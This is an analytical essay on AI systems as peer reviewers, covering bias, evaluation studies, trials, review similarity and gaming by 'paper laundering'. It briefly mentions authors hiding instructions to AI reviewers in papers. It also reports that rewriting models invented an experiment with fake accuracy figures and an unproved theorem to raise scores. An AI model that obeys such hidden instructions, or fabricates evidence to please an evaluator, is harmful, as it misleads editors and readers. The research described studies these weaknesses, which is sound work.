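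Removing names and affiliations works more reliably with an AI reviewer than with a human one, because software can confirm that they never reach the model, while a human reviewer may remember the work from a conference talk. AI bias is therefore easier to correct when it depends on information an organiser can cut from the file. The case is much weaker for bias based on language, topic and other features of the paper itself, and an audit finds only the biases that someone thought to test. If one model reviews every submission, any remaining bias will also push every verdict in the same direction.

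### What blinding cannot hide

A model may recognise a paper without being told who wrote it. GPT-4o mini correctly named who wrote six of the ten papers that Howell and colleagues used. The journal had published them after the model's training data ended, but earlier drafts and press coverage had already put the titles and names online. The researchers had to alter the titles and abstracts before the model stopped recognising the papers.

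The text contains clues to who wrote it, even if the model has never seen the paper. Tomkins and colleagues cite work by Hill and Provost, whose software identified who wrote blinded papers 40 to 50% of the time, and about 80% of the time for authors with at least 100 earlier publications. Human reviewers seem to recognize authors less often, or at least to report it less often. In *The Role of Author Identities in Peer Review* (2023), reviewers offered no guess about authorship in 70 to 86% of reviews.

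Checking novelty makes blinding even harder, because an AI reviewer needs to search the literature and may find the submission's own preprint with the authors' names on it. A separate program could run the search, discard any version of the submission and remove authors' names from everything else before the reviewer reads it. Even then, the reviewer could sometimes guess where the work was done. An experiment that used thousands of expensive processors probably came from a large company, and a study of patients in one district probably came from a nearby hospital.

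Hiding names can also hurt some authors who lack prestige. Tomkins and colleagues describe an experiment by Rebecca Blank with 1,498 economics papers, in which foreign authors, authors outside universities and those at middle-ranking institutions did better when reviewers could see who they were.

The effect of language on an AI reviewer's marks needs a separate audit, because removing the authors' names from a paper leaves its language unchanged. An editor could prepare a fluent and an awkward version of each paper, and an expert could confirm that both make the same claims and report the same evidence. The AI reviewer could fairly give the awkward version a lower mark for clarity, but it should give both versions the same mark for rigour.

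## Testing whether AI reviews are good

An AI reviewer can treat all authors alike and still write unhelpful reviews. Some tests count how many of the human reviewers' points an AI review also makes. Others have authors, editors or another model judge which review is better, and a few trials measure what people do after they receive AI feedback. An AI reviewer can do well on one test and badly on another.

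### Overlap with human comments

In *Beyond Rating*, Li and colleagues had a language model split every review into single points and decide which points in the AI review matched one in a human review. They calculated two figures:

precision = share of the AI review's points that match a point from any human reviewer

recall = share of one human reviewer's points that the AI review also makes, for the reviewer it matches best

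Suppose an AI review makes 12 points. One matches a point from the first human reviewer, who made four, and three others match points from the second, who made five. Precision counts matches with either reviewer, so it is 4/12, or 33%. Recall uses only the reviewer with the best match, so it is 3/5, or 60%. Using the best match is sensible because human reviewers raise different points, and no single review could cover them all.

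Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest recall, raising 46% of the weaknesses that human reviewers raised, but only 23% of the weaknesses it raised matched one of theirs. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a recall of 36% and a precision of 31%. OpenReviewer's results showed that a model can give ratings close to those of human reviewers and still raise few of the same weaknesses.

Long reviews have an advantage in recall, because every extra point is another chance to match a concern a human reviewer raised. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) reports that AI reviews covered more of these concerns than individual human reviewers did, but that the lead largely disappeared after controlling for length. More encouragingly, the GPT model in the study recovered a larger share of the concerns classed as essential than of the minor ones.

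The main weakness of overlap tests is that they use human reviews as an answer key, even though human reviewers miss most planted errors. An AI reviewer's precision falls when it finds a gap in a proof that every human reviewer missed, and rises when it repeats an unfair complaint that reviewers often make. Overlap can show that an AI reviewer attends to the same things as people, but not that it is a better reviewer.

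Researchers can ask experts to judge each criticism on its merits, which removes the need for an answer key. The CMU Paper Reviewer project at Carnegie Mellon University had scientists do this. On whole reviews, GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer for 48.6% of papers. The project also compared its own tool with two other public ones on a benchmark of 78 papers. Its tool made 4.7 criticisms per paper with a precision of 95.5%, while the others made 11.1 and 18.6 with a precision of just under 60%. The project also built the benchmark, so an outside test would be more convincing.

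Another approach is to compare how well a model agrees with human raters with how well the raters agree with each other. *Just Ask the Model* found that GPT-5 Pro's ranking of 60 working papers in economics and social science by overall quality agreed with human raters at least as well as they agreed with each other. This makes the model a plausible extra rater, but people agree so little that matching them is not a demanding standard.

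### An AI reviewer against paid experts

Most comparisons use reviews by unpaid volunteers, some of whom probably rushed. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) uses a stronger baseline, reviews from rapidPeer. King and Worthington's institute at Harvard runs this service, which pays experts from other universities to review academics' drafts before they go to a journal. Reviewers must read the whole paper and write at least a page and a half of constructive advice. The service tells them not to focus on whether the paper suits a particular journal. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of the review they received as high or very high.

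King and Worthington used every eligible submission from 2019 to 2026. This gave them 124 papers and 134 human reviews, because ten papers had two. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed each paper under two conditions:

- In the *matched* condition, it received the anonymous manuscript and the same guidelines as the human reviewers, with no other tools.
- In the *tuned* condition, it received a prompt written for the purpose and could search the web, which it did 12.4 times per review on average. King and Worthington wrote this prompt before any judging began and left the judging criteria out of it.

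The matched condition is the fairer comparison, but it isn't perfectly equal. Human reviewers could consult supplementary files that Claude never received. Claude may have trained on work that came out after the authors submitted their drafts, and King and Worthington separately checked for the effect of this.

The AI judge was GPT-5.5, from a different developer. For each paper, it first identified the relevant topics, so that it wouldn't compare comments on figures for a paper that had none. It then ranked the two reviews overall and compared them topic by topic. Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’* lists the seven topics as sources, weaknesses, methods, theory and ideas, framing, communication, and figures and tables.

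GPT-5.5 chose the AI review in every pair, and AI reviews had the higher average rating in all seven areas. In *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, Turner (2026) reports that three former editors of leading journals also judged ten randomly selected pairs, without knowing that one review in each came from a model, and chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements. The AI reviews cited no invented sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate.

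The editors' verdict is more informative than the AI judge's. Models from different developers are trained on much of the same text and may have similar preferences, and Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviewers agree with each other far more than with people. But ten pairs is a small sample. Even if all 30 judgements were independent, the true preference rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 95%, and the uncertainty is greater than that because the three editors judged the same ten pairs.

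King and Worthington had little to gain from this result. King told Times Higher Education that they had expected to find a good justification for human reviewing and that rapidPeer will now have to change what it does.

### Objections to the comparison

The judges may have rewarded good presentation. Musgrave objects in *The Machine Starts* that they had no access to the papers, so they could compare only how the reviews read. GPT-5.5 did make its overall ranking from the reviews alone, so a well-organised review that misreads the paper could win. King and Worthington partly answer this by checking the reviews' claims against the manuscripts, and the AI reviews did better on this check. But a list of accurate but trivial comments would pass it, so it doesn't show whether a reviewer noticed what mattered most.

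Contrary to another of Musgrave's claims, the study did test form separately from substance. King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style, and the AI reviews still won. The AI reviews also won when King and Worthington compared only reviews of similar length. These checks make it unlikely that polish or length alone explains the result.

Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, relays several other criticisms. One is that nearly all the papers were quantitative. King and Worthington say the papers varied widely and included purely qualitative studies, but both descriptions can be true if there were only a few qualitative ones. Another is that a language model drew up the dimensions for comparing the reviews, and these might favour qualities that models tend to have, though King and Worthington did ask experts to check them. Critics also suspect that the people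 judging the reviews were not specialists in the papers' subjects. A non-specialist would struggle to notice that a sensible-looking suggestion had failed in that field years ago.

The instructions to rapidPeer reviewers limit the conclusion more than any of these points. Reviewers are told to give comprehensive advice, and a model can easily give every page the same attention. Musgrave argues that the best human reviewers instead find the few most important problems and deal with them properly. An editor making a decision may prefer that kind of review. Turner likewise notes that the study covers only how reviewing helps authors improve a paper, not how it helps editors decide what to publish.

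King and Worthington also state that they did not measure how much later revisions improved the papers. Their study is good evidence that a strong model can write feedback that experienced readers prefer to feedback from well-paid experts, but it does not show whether following that feedback leads to better papers.

### The AAAI-26 pilot

AAAI tried AI reviewing on live submissions. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system produced one clearly labelled review for each of 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under $1 per paper. OpenAI donated the computing credits.

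The system examines a paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It can run code to check calculations and search the web for related work. It then drafts a review, checks the draft for unsupported claims and missing details, and revises it. The final review contains no score or recommendation.

Authors and committee members could rate both human and AI reviews by agreeing or disagreeing with statements on a scale from −2 to 2. The AI reviews did better on six of nine criteria. The table shows the differences that Biswas and colleagues report in the text.

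| Quality of the review | Which reviews did better | Difference in average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | AI | 0.67 |
| Raising points that readers had not considered | AI | 0.61 |
| Suggesting improvements to presentation | AI | 0.54 |
| Suggesting improvements to research design | AI | 0.49 |
| Thoroughness | AI | 0.48 |
| Not overemphasising minor issues | Human | 0.38 |
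| Avoiding technical errors of its own | Human | 0.22 |
| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | Human | 0.11 |

The survey received 5,834 responses, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Bias is a more serious concern. Participation was voluntary, and all respondents knew which reviews came from the AI system. Authors also supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews, and they favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. One reason may be that the AI reviews had no scores, whereas a human reviewer could give a paper a low score and contribute to its rejection.

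Only 25 of the responses came from area chairs, who most need to know which criticisms should affect the decision. Among reviewers and chairs together, 46.6% agreed that the AI review found problems a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper. The most common complaint in written comments was that the AI reviews judged novelty and significance poorly. Lu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they tested GPT-4o's scores against later publication.

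Biswas and colleagues also planted 783 errors in papers from the previous year's conference and ran the system on them. The system found 64% of the errors, compared with 43% for a single prompt. Detection improved most for errors in a paper's story, from 35% to 67%. For errors of correctness, it rose from 61% to 76%.

Significance was the hardest category. The stage devoted to it caught 53% of the errors, but only 45% appeared in the final review, so the system found some problems and then left them out when it combined the results. An organiser could recover these by keeping each stage's report for the area chair. The benchmark compares the system with a simpler prompt, so it doesn't show how many of the same errors a human reviewer would find.

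### Why comparisons at journals disagree

Studies at medical journals have produced mixed results. The BMJ Group is comparing reviews by five AI models with human reviews of 200 submissions. *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions*, by Alahdab, Franco and colleagues, reports preliminary data for only five submissions. An experienced editor rated 25 AI reviews and 10 human reviews using the Review Quality Instrument, which has eight questions scored from 1 to 5. AI reviews averaged 4.12 for identifying strengths and weaknesses and 4.00 for constructiveness, while human reviews averaged 2.70 and 3.00.

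These gaps are large, but they reflect one person's opinion of reviews of five papers. Alahdab and colleagues plan to add a second editor and to ask authors what they thought of both kinds of review.

King and Worthington cite two larger studies with opposite results. Rajakumar and colleagues compared reviews of 119 articles in *BMJ Open* and found that human reviewers raised more detailed and varied substantive points than ChatGPT. Zancanaro and colleagues had two editors rate reviews of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal. The editors, who did not know which reviews were AI-written, rated those by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini higher than the human ones on five of seven criteria.

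| Comparison | AI reviewer | How the researchers judged the reviews | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and Worthington, 124 drafts | Claude Opus 4.8 | Preferences and ratings by GPT-5.5 and three former editors | AI better in every area |
| Biswas and colleagues, 22,977 papers | A system with five stages | Survey of authors and committee, who knew which review was AI | AI better on six of nine criteria |
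| Alahdab and colleagues, five submissions so far | Five models, one prompt | Ratings by one editor | AI clearly better on three of eight questions |
| *BMJ Open*, 119 articles | ChatGPT | Detail and variety of the points raised | Human better |
| Cardiology journal, 40 manuscripts | Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini | Ratings by two editors, who did not know which were AI | AI better on five of seven criteria |

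The *BMJ Open* and cardiology results could both be right, because they measure different outcomes. A review can earn high ratings for being clear, well organised and constructive, yet raise fewer substantive points than a blunt review by a specialist.

The choice of model could also explain much of the disagreement. Zubeldia and colleagues found large differences between leading models given the same instruction. A result for "ChatGPT" is therefore weak evidence about other models or later versions of ChatGPT. The BMJ Group's preliminary results include models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, which are much older than the Claude Opus 4.8 that King and Worthington used.

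The quality of an AI review also depends on the instructions given to the model. The AAAI benchmark shows how much a staged process can improve on a single prompt, and the BMJ Group used a single prompt for every submission. A journal that found AI reviews disappointing might have got better ones from the same model with better instructions.

Finally, raters want different things from a review. Authors may value advice they can use, and editors may value help with a decision. In the AAAI survey, authors and committee members rated the same types of review, but the size of the AI advantage differed between the two groups. The five comparisons in the table differ in too many ways to work out how much each factor contributed. A study could separate the factors by having authors, editors and specialists all rate one set of reviews that includes output from several models and prompts.

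The results on accuracy also seem to conflict. King and Worthington found fewer incorrect claims in AI reviews, while respondents at AAAI thought AI reviews more likely to contain technical errors. One reason may be that the models and papers differed. AAAI's respondents mentioned misread equations and tables, and AI papers often contain both. Length could be another reason. Suppose a human review makes 10 claims with a 9% chance of error in each, and an AI review makes 40 claims with a 3% chance. Each claim in the AI review is less likely to be wrong, but the whole review has about a 70% chance of containing at least one error, compared with 61% for the human review.

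### Scoring reviews without a correct answer

Overlap tests need good human reviews, and ratings need good judges. *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (2024) introduces a measure meant to depend less on either, the Generative Estimator for Mutual Information (GEM). It estimates how much an AI review helps predict what a human reviewer wrote about the same paper, without assuming that the human reviewer was right.

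Mutual information measures this help in bits:

information = average of log₂ [ P(human review, given the AI review) / P(human review) ]

If the AI review makes the human review no easier to predict, the fraction is 1 and the information is 0. Real reviews are long and varied, so GEM uses a language model to estimate the probabilities.

In a simple case, reviewers can make only one complaint, that a study lacks a control group. A human reviewer raises it for 20 out of 100 papers. AI reviewer A also raises it for 20 papers, 12 of which are the same ones. AI reviewer B raises it for all 100.

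| | AI reviewer A | AI reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that receive the complaint | 20 | 100 |
| Share of the human reviewer's complaints matched | 60% | 100% |
| Chance of a human complaint when the AI complains | 60% | 20% |
| Chance of a human complaint when the AI does not | 10% | Never arises |
| Information | 0.15 bits | 0 bits |

Reviewer B scores higher than reviewer A on recall, although B's reviews are useless. B makes the same complaint about every paper, so readers learn nothing about any particular paper from it, and A scores higher on information. The information measure is therefore useful against AI reviewers that produce long lists of standard criticisms.

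The human reviewer doesn't have to be reliable. If the reviewer carelessly leaves out half of the complaints at random, A's information falls from 0.15 to about 0.06 bits, but B's stays at 0. Random omissions make the difference harder to detect but don't reverse it, and averaging over more papers can compensate.

Bias that human and AI reviewers share is harder to deal with. If both mark down papers from an unfashionable subfield, the AI reviews will help to predict the human ones and so score higher. An AI review can also make a human review easier to predict just by summarising the paper, since both will mention the same topic. Supplying the paper's abstract when estimating both probabilities would reduce this effect. If only the AI reviewer notices a real error, its score stays the same, whereas its precision would fall.

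The same work builds a benchmark, GRE-bench, on this measure. Conferences release new papers and reviews every year, so testers can use reviews that a model could not have seen in training. The published results use reviews from ICLR 2023, which recent models may have trained on, so a ranking of current models should use newer reviews.

### What people do with AI feedback

Randomised trials can show whether AI feedback changes what people do. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes a trial at ICLR 2025 in which the organisers and researchers tested a system that comments on a human reviewer's draft. They hoped to reduce the number of vague and uninformative reviews, and they randomly selected which reviews received feedback. The comments arrived about an hour after a reviewer first submitted a review, and only the reviewer and the programme chairs could see them. Reviewers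 could ignore the feedback, and the system never altered their reviews.

The system commented on more than 20,000 reviews, and 27% of the reviewers who received feedback revised their reviews. According to *KI beurteilt wissenschaftliche Arbeiten besser*, an article in the Swiss computer magazine PCtipp, these reviewers adopted more than 12,000 suggestions, and the revised reviews were typically 80 words longer than those in the control group. Experts who did not know which reviews had received AI feedback rated those reviews clearer and more informative.

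The 80-word difference may partly reflect which reviewers chose to revise. Feedback was assigned at random, but acting on it was voluntary, and conscientious reviewers may have been more likely to revise and to write longer reviews even without feedback. Comparing everyone who received feedback with everyone who did not would avoid this problem. If feedback added 80 words to the 27% of reviews that changed and nothing to the rest, the average increase would be about 22 words.

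Clearer reviews help authors, so this trial supports using AI to coach reviewers. It is weaker evidence that coaching improves decisions, because a clearer review can still contain a mistaken objection.

In a larger trial in early 2024, Binglu Wang, Yian Yin and their colleagues generated comments on recent preprints and sent them directly to a randomly chosen group of authors. The experiment, described in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026), covered more than 31,000 manuscripts from 150 fields and 133 countries and regions. Yanjiang (2026), in *When AI Whispered to Thousands of Papers*, reports that authors who received feedback were 12.55% more likely to post a revised version within a month.

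That percentage is relative. If 10% of authors would have revised without feedback, about 11.3% would revise with it, or roughly one more paper in every 80. The effect was strongest among early-career researchers, teams with fewer highly cited papers, and authors from regions where English is not the main language of research. These authors may have fewer colleagues to ask for comments, so free AI feedback could reduce that disadvantage. Authors who received the feedback were also more likely to use language models in later papers.

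The control group received no message, so the trial can't separate the effect of the comments from the effect of being contacted. Some authors might have revised after an email that only reminded them of their preprint. A second control group that received such a reminder would separate the two effects. Yanjiang also points out that the trial shows more revisions but doesn't show that they improved the papers. The comments came from early 2024 models, so the effect could differ with current ones.

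NeurIPS designed its 2026 experiment to study reviewers while they write. It assigns the conditions separately for each paper, so the same person may work alone on one review and use a model for another. This helps separate the model's effect from differences between reviewers. The organisers also log all of the reviewers' prompts and the model's answers, which could show whether reviewers use the model to check their own ideas or to get ideas from it. The experiment includes only reviewers who volunteered and papers whose authors agreed, so the results may not apply to people who would rather avoid language models. The main outcome is the area chairs' assessment of the reviews, and chairs may miss errors that the reviewers also missed.

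A trial could measure how much reviews improve papers. Organisers would randomly assign each draft a human or AI review and give all authors the same time to revise. Specialists would then compare each draft with its revision, without knowing which kind of review it had received, and judge how much the evidence and argument had improved. They should also record changes for the worse, because authors may follow bad advice to satisfy a reviewer.

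Such a trial would need about 180 drafts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between the groups. rapidPeer collected 124 eligible submissions in about seven years, but a large conference could recruit enough authors in one season.

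## When papers are written to please an AI reviewer

Authors who revise a paper after AI feedback may improve the research or only raise the paper's score from an AI reviewer. The economist Charles Goodhart described a similar problem in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. *Goodhart's law* is now best known in a later wording, which Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) quote in *Review Arcade*: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

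An AI reviewer's score may be a fair guide to quality as long as nobody writes to raise it. Careful researchers often write clear introductions, so a model that rewards clear introductions will often reward careful research. Once any author can get a clear introduction from a language model in a minute, it is much weaker evidence of careful research. Lu and colleagues point to a precedent in finance, where companies revised their disclosures after learning that machines read them.

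Thousands of authors can consult the same language model about their drafts as often as they like, which they can't do with the people who will later review their papers. ICML and NeurIPS already offer authors an AI tool before the deadline. This carries little risk while the tool has no part in the decision. If a conference used the same system to score submissions, every author could test drafts on it and revise them before submitting.

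Part of an author's gain from rehearsing is luck. Scores vary between runs, so the highest-scoring of ten drafts may have had a lucky run, and that advantage disappears when the conference runs the model again. The advantage from matching the model's stable preference for certain phrasing remains. If every paper gained equally from that preference, the ranking would stay the same and authors would only have wasted their time. But some papers gain more than others, and if one that deserves 6.2 gains half a point while one that deserves 6.5 gains nothing, the weaker paper ranks higher.

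You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, model how this changes what authors do. An author spends a share e of their effort on research and the rest on appearances. Reviewers properly check a paper's claims with probability q, and γ is how well appearances pay when they don't:

expected score = f(e) + (1 − q) × γ × (1 − e)

The return on research, f(e), grows more slowly as effort e increases. Suppose f(e) = 2e − e² and reviewers check one paper in ten. With γ at 1, the author does best by spending 55% of their effort on research. If easier rewriting doubles γ, the best share falls to 10%. Checking half of all papers would raise it to 50%, even with γ still doubled. The curve is invented, and the model leaves out authors who care about being right or about their reputation, but it shows why the effect of an AI reviewer depends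 on how often someone checks the underlying work.

### How similar AI reviews are

*Review diversity* is the degree to which different reviewers notice different things about a paper. Baumann and colleagues argue that an AI reviewer must preserve this diversity and resist gaming before a conference lets it judge papers. They don't consider these two conditions sufficient, and they conclude that current systems meet neither.

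To measure diversity, they turned each review into an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar content and wording get similar lists. The similarity of two reviews, sim, is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction. One measure averages this over all pairs of reviews of the same paper. The other averages it over pairs in which each review is about a different paper. If one paper has reviews r₁ to r_m and another has reviews s₁ to s_k:

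similarity within a paper = 2/(m(m − 1)) × Σ_{i<j} sim(r_i, r_j)

similarity across papers = 1/(m × k) × Σ_i Σ_j sim(r_i, s_j)

Baumann and colleagues first compared reviews across papers in the ICLR 2026 data, using Pangram's labels. The average similarity was 0.486 for fully AI-generated reviews and 0.467 for the rest. They found a difference in all 21 of the conference's subject areas, but it is small. The averages differ by 0.29 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If the similarities follow bell curves, a random pair of AI-generated reviews is more alike than a random pair of other reviews about 58% of the time. The AI-generated reviews were also longer, and d fell to 0.14 when they compared only reviews of 261 to 672 words.

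The differences were much larger in a simulation with 60 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 papers. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed each paper using the same fixed prompt. They also reviewed versions that a language model had rewritten to raise their scores.

| Average similarity | Human reviews | AI reviews of original papers | AI reviews of rewritten papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same paper | 0.811 | 0.882 | 0.891 |
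| Same paper, weaknesses and questions only | 0.658 | 0.835 | 0.850 |
| Different papers, GPT-5.1 | 0.470 | 0.646 | 0.657 |
| Different papers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.470 | 0.553 | 0.564 |

Part of this similarity comes from stock phrases. Claude used "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of the papers. But in a sample of 2,000 AI-generated reviews from the real conference, the most common phrase appeared in only 0.8%, close to the 0.5% for other reviews. Reviewers there presumably used many models and prompts, so the simulation probably shows what would happen if a conference ran one or two models with a single prompt. An organiser could realistically do that, but the simulation is a poor guide to what happens when individual reviewers choose their own tools.

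Baumann and colleagues also tested how well human and AI review scores predicted ICLR's decisions. They used the AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher average score than a randomly chosen rejected one, so guessing gives 0.5. Across 8,015 papers with at least one review of each kind, the AUC was 0.822 for human scores and 0.710 for AI scores.

Much of this gap may come from the number of reviews. Only about a fifth of reviews were AI-generated, so a typical paper probably had several human scores to average and just one AI score. Among the 1,850 papers with at least two human and two AI reviews, the gap was smaller, at 0.798 against 0.751. The area chairs also used these scores to make their decisions, and may have given less weight to reviews that looked machine-written.

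### Why shared errors survive averaging

How well averaging cancels reviewers' errors depends on r, the correlation between the errors of two reviewers. If the error of a single reviewer has variance v, the error of the average of n reviewers has variance:

v × (r + (1 − r)/n)

The table shows how much of a single reviewer's error variance is left.

| Reviewers | Independent errors (r = 0) | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
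|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| 4 | 25% | 40% | 62.5% |
| 100 | 1% | 20.8% | 50.5% |

If r is 0.5, a hundred reviewers are no better than two independent ones. An organiser who replaced four people with four runs of similar models could therefore lose most of the benefit of having four reviews, even if each run were as accurate as the person it replaced.

It is tempting to take r from the correlation of 0.49 that Baumann and colleagues found between the scores of GPT-5.1 and Claude. But two good reviewers would also agree because some papers really are better than others. If h is the share of the variance in AI scores that comes from real quality, then:

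observed correlation = h + (1 − h) × r

If h were 0.49, the models' errors would be completely independent. If h were 0, r would be 0.49.

The human scores allow a rough estimate of r, the correlation between the two models' errors. In the same 60 papers, the correlation was 0.14 between two human scores and 0.15 between a human score and an AI score. If these scores share only real quality, apart from errors common to the two models, then quality explains about 16% of the variance in AI scores (0.15² / 0.14), and r is about 0.4. The average of four AI reviewers' scores would still have 55% of the error variance of one reviewer's score. This estimate could easily be wrong, because human reviewers share biases too, and with only 60 papers the true correlation between the two models' scores could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.27 to 0.66.

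### Paper laundering

Some authors have hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers, which most conferences forbid and punish with rejection. Baumann and colleagues studied *paper laundering*, in which a language model automatically rewrites a paper to raise its AI review score without improving the science. Nobody checks the result, and the rewrite costs about $0.25 per paper. Paper laundering is harder to forbid than hidden instructions because authors are allowed to use AI openly to improve their writing.

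A language model was given each of the 60 papers with an AI review of it, and asked to write a version that would score higher. The experiment used four prompts, two rewriting models and three reviewing models, for a total of 24 conditions. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale, and the gain was statistically significant in nearly every condition. GPT-5.4 was the more effective rewriter for every reviewing model. The GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did, which fits the tendency of models to favour text like their own.

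The papers also became more alike. The average similarity between the abstracts and introductions of different papers rose from 0.497 to 0.529 (d = 1.02). Baumann and colleagues say they compared 6,903 pairs from 60 papers, but 60 papers form only 1,770 pairs. 118 texts would form exactly 6,903 pairs, so they may have included two versions of most papers. This would probably change the averages very little, but it would make the sample look larger than it is.

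A gain of 0.45 points matters most for papers near the threshold, and some of it could be a reward for fabricated evidence rather than style. Baumann and colleagues read the changes in five papers that had gained at least a point. Most were stylistic, such as more confident abstracts, but one paper had acquired an experiment with invented accuracy figures and another had acquired a new theorem without a proof. The prompts had asked the model to address every weakness and add missing content, and a model that can't run experiments may respond by making them up. Rewarding fabrication is a worse failure than rewarding polished prose, and an editor would need a different remedy for it.

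### When only the wording changes

Hatzel and colleagues tried to separate the two. They took 984 papers submitted to ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for the main computational linguistics conferences. One model, Qwen3.6-35B, reviewed each paper and proposed edits over ten rounds, and a separate check rejected types of edits that the rules did not allow. The model also scored the unedited papers repeatedly, to show how much its scores vary by chance.

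| Edits allowed | Papers whose score rose | Papers whose score fell | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 28% | −0.03 |
| Cosmetic only | 36% | 22% | 0.20 |
| Prompt based on Baumann and colleagues' | 31% | 25% | 0.07 |
| Anything, including invented evidence | 36% | 28% | 0.10 |

The first row is the baseline for the others, and it shows that 27% of papers scored higher with no edits at all. After cosmetic edits, more than a third did. Cosmetic editing had a real but small effect, which was larger for papers that had been rejected (d = 0.32).

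The prompt based on the laundering study had no significant effect by Hatzel and colleagues' strict standard. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because they had removed the instructions that could lead to more than cosmetic changes. They also used a different editing model and a coarser scale, on which small gains may not show. Letting the model invent evidence helped less than they expected. They suggest that invented material may have contradicted the rest of the paper, or that the model's safety training kept it from inventing much.

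*No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (Yang, Sha and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect, with changes in presentation alone raising AI scores by an average of 1.21 points out of ten. When the team repeated one-shot laundering on their own papers, the gain was only 0.25 to 0.33. Under their stronger method, papers that lacked important experiments gained at first and then levelled off at about 5.0 to 5.5, so the missing evidence still affected the AI reviewers' scores.

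A cautious reading is that a single automatic rewrite raises a paper's score by a fraction of a point, and a determined author can raise it by about a point. The gain depends on the reviewing model, the prompt and the paper. All of these studies used models that are now outdated, and newer ones may be better at both reviewing and rewriting.

### Does rewriting make papers better?

One objection is that a clearer paper deserves a higher score. This is partly right, because a paper that readers can follow is more useful to them, and rewriting may help authors who work in a second language. Baumann and colleagues reply that laundering involves no human oversight or new experiments, and that it makes papers more uniform even when it makes them clearer.

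Separate scores for each criterion help to show whether a reworded paper deserves a higher score. Better wording can justify a higher mark for clarity, and perhaps for significance, but not for soundness. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that rewording raised AI reviewers' marks for soundness as well as their overall scores. This is good evidence that the models were rewarding wording where they should have ignored it.

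Neither Baumann and colleagues nor Hatzel and colleagues had human reviewers score both versions of each paper. If specialists who didn't know which version they were reading also raised their scores by 0.45 points, it would be hard to blame the AI reviewer in particular. The case against the AI reviewer would be much stronger if the specialists raised only their marks for clarity.

The same gap weakens any claim that people are harder to fool. Authors have always written with reviewers in mind, and some researchers have formed collusion rings, in which they secretly agree to favour one another's papers. Baumann and colleagues answer that tricking one human reviewer doesn't help with the next, whereas one rewriting method works on several models. That is true of collusion but less so of writing, since a confident abstract may impress many people. The firmer difference is that an author can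 test a draft on an AI reviewer for less than a dollar and try again a few minutes later, but has to guess a human reviewer's preferences.

Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that the measure of diversity is also open to challenge. Embeddings capture wording and topic, so two reviews can look alike when they find different flaws in similar language, or look different when they make the same point in different words. It is reassuring that the gap between human and AI reviews grew when the comparison left out summaries and used only weaknesses and questions, but those sections also contain stock phrases.

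Counting the different valid problems raised across a set of reviews would be more informative. In Litvak's test on psychology papers, the systems together caught many more of the planted errors than the best one did alone, so different systems notice different errors. The test didn't include four human reviewers, so we can't tell from it whether people would have differed more.

### Using several models

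Litvak's result is also the best argument for using a variety of models. If the models' errors are less correlated, averaging removes more of them. An organiser could also pick a model at random for each paper, so that authors wouldn't know which one to write for.

This offers limited protection. The GPT rewrites in the laundering study raised Claude's scores too, and Li and colleagues found that gains from rewording carried over to other models and prompts. Random assignment also adds luck, and authors could fairly complain about that, because Hatzel and colleagues found that changing the prompt could make the same model noticeably more generous or strict. The organisers would at least have to adjust for each version's average leniency.

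Lu and colleagues advise journals to keep the model and prompt under their own control, while Baumann and colleagues want conferences to publish their prompts and model versions so that outsiders can audit them. A conference could publish the criteria and test results before the deadline and the exact prompt after the decisions. It would lose little by doing so, because changes that raise a paper's score with one AI reviewer tend to raise it with others too.

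Adding reviewers, human or AI, has limits too. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, point out that one poorly supported review can still sway the decision, and that existing studies do not establish how many reviewers would be enough. They propose that someone other than the reviewer check the evidence for an important judgement before the judgement reaches the people who decide. If an AI reviewer praised a paper's "strong results", for example, the praise would count only after a person or a separate system had found those results. Leaving out the overall score, as AAAI did in its pilot, would also help, since authors would then have no single number to aim for.

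### Scoring what someone has checked

You et al. think AI should verify claims instead of imitating reviews. A system could link each main claim to its evidence, run the code, repeat an experiment with different random starting points, or search for a counterexample to a theorem. An editor would receive the commands and results. Rewriting the introduction doesn't change a program's output, so verification removes much of the reward for polish and, in their model, raises q.

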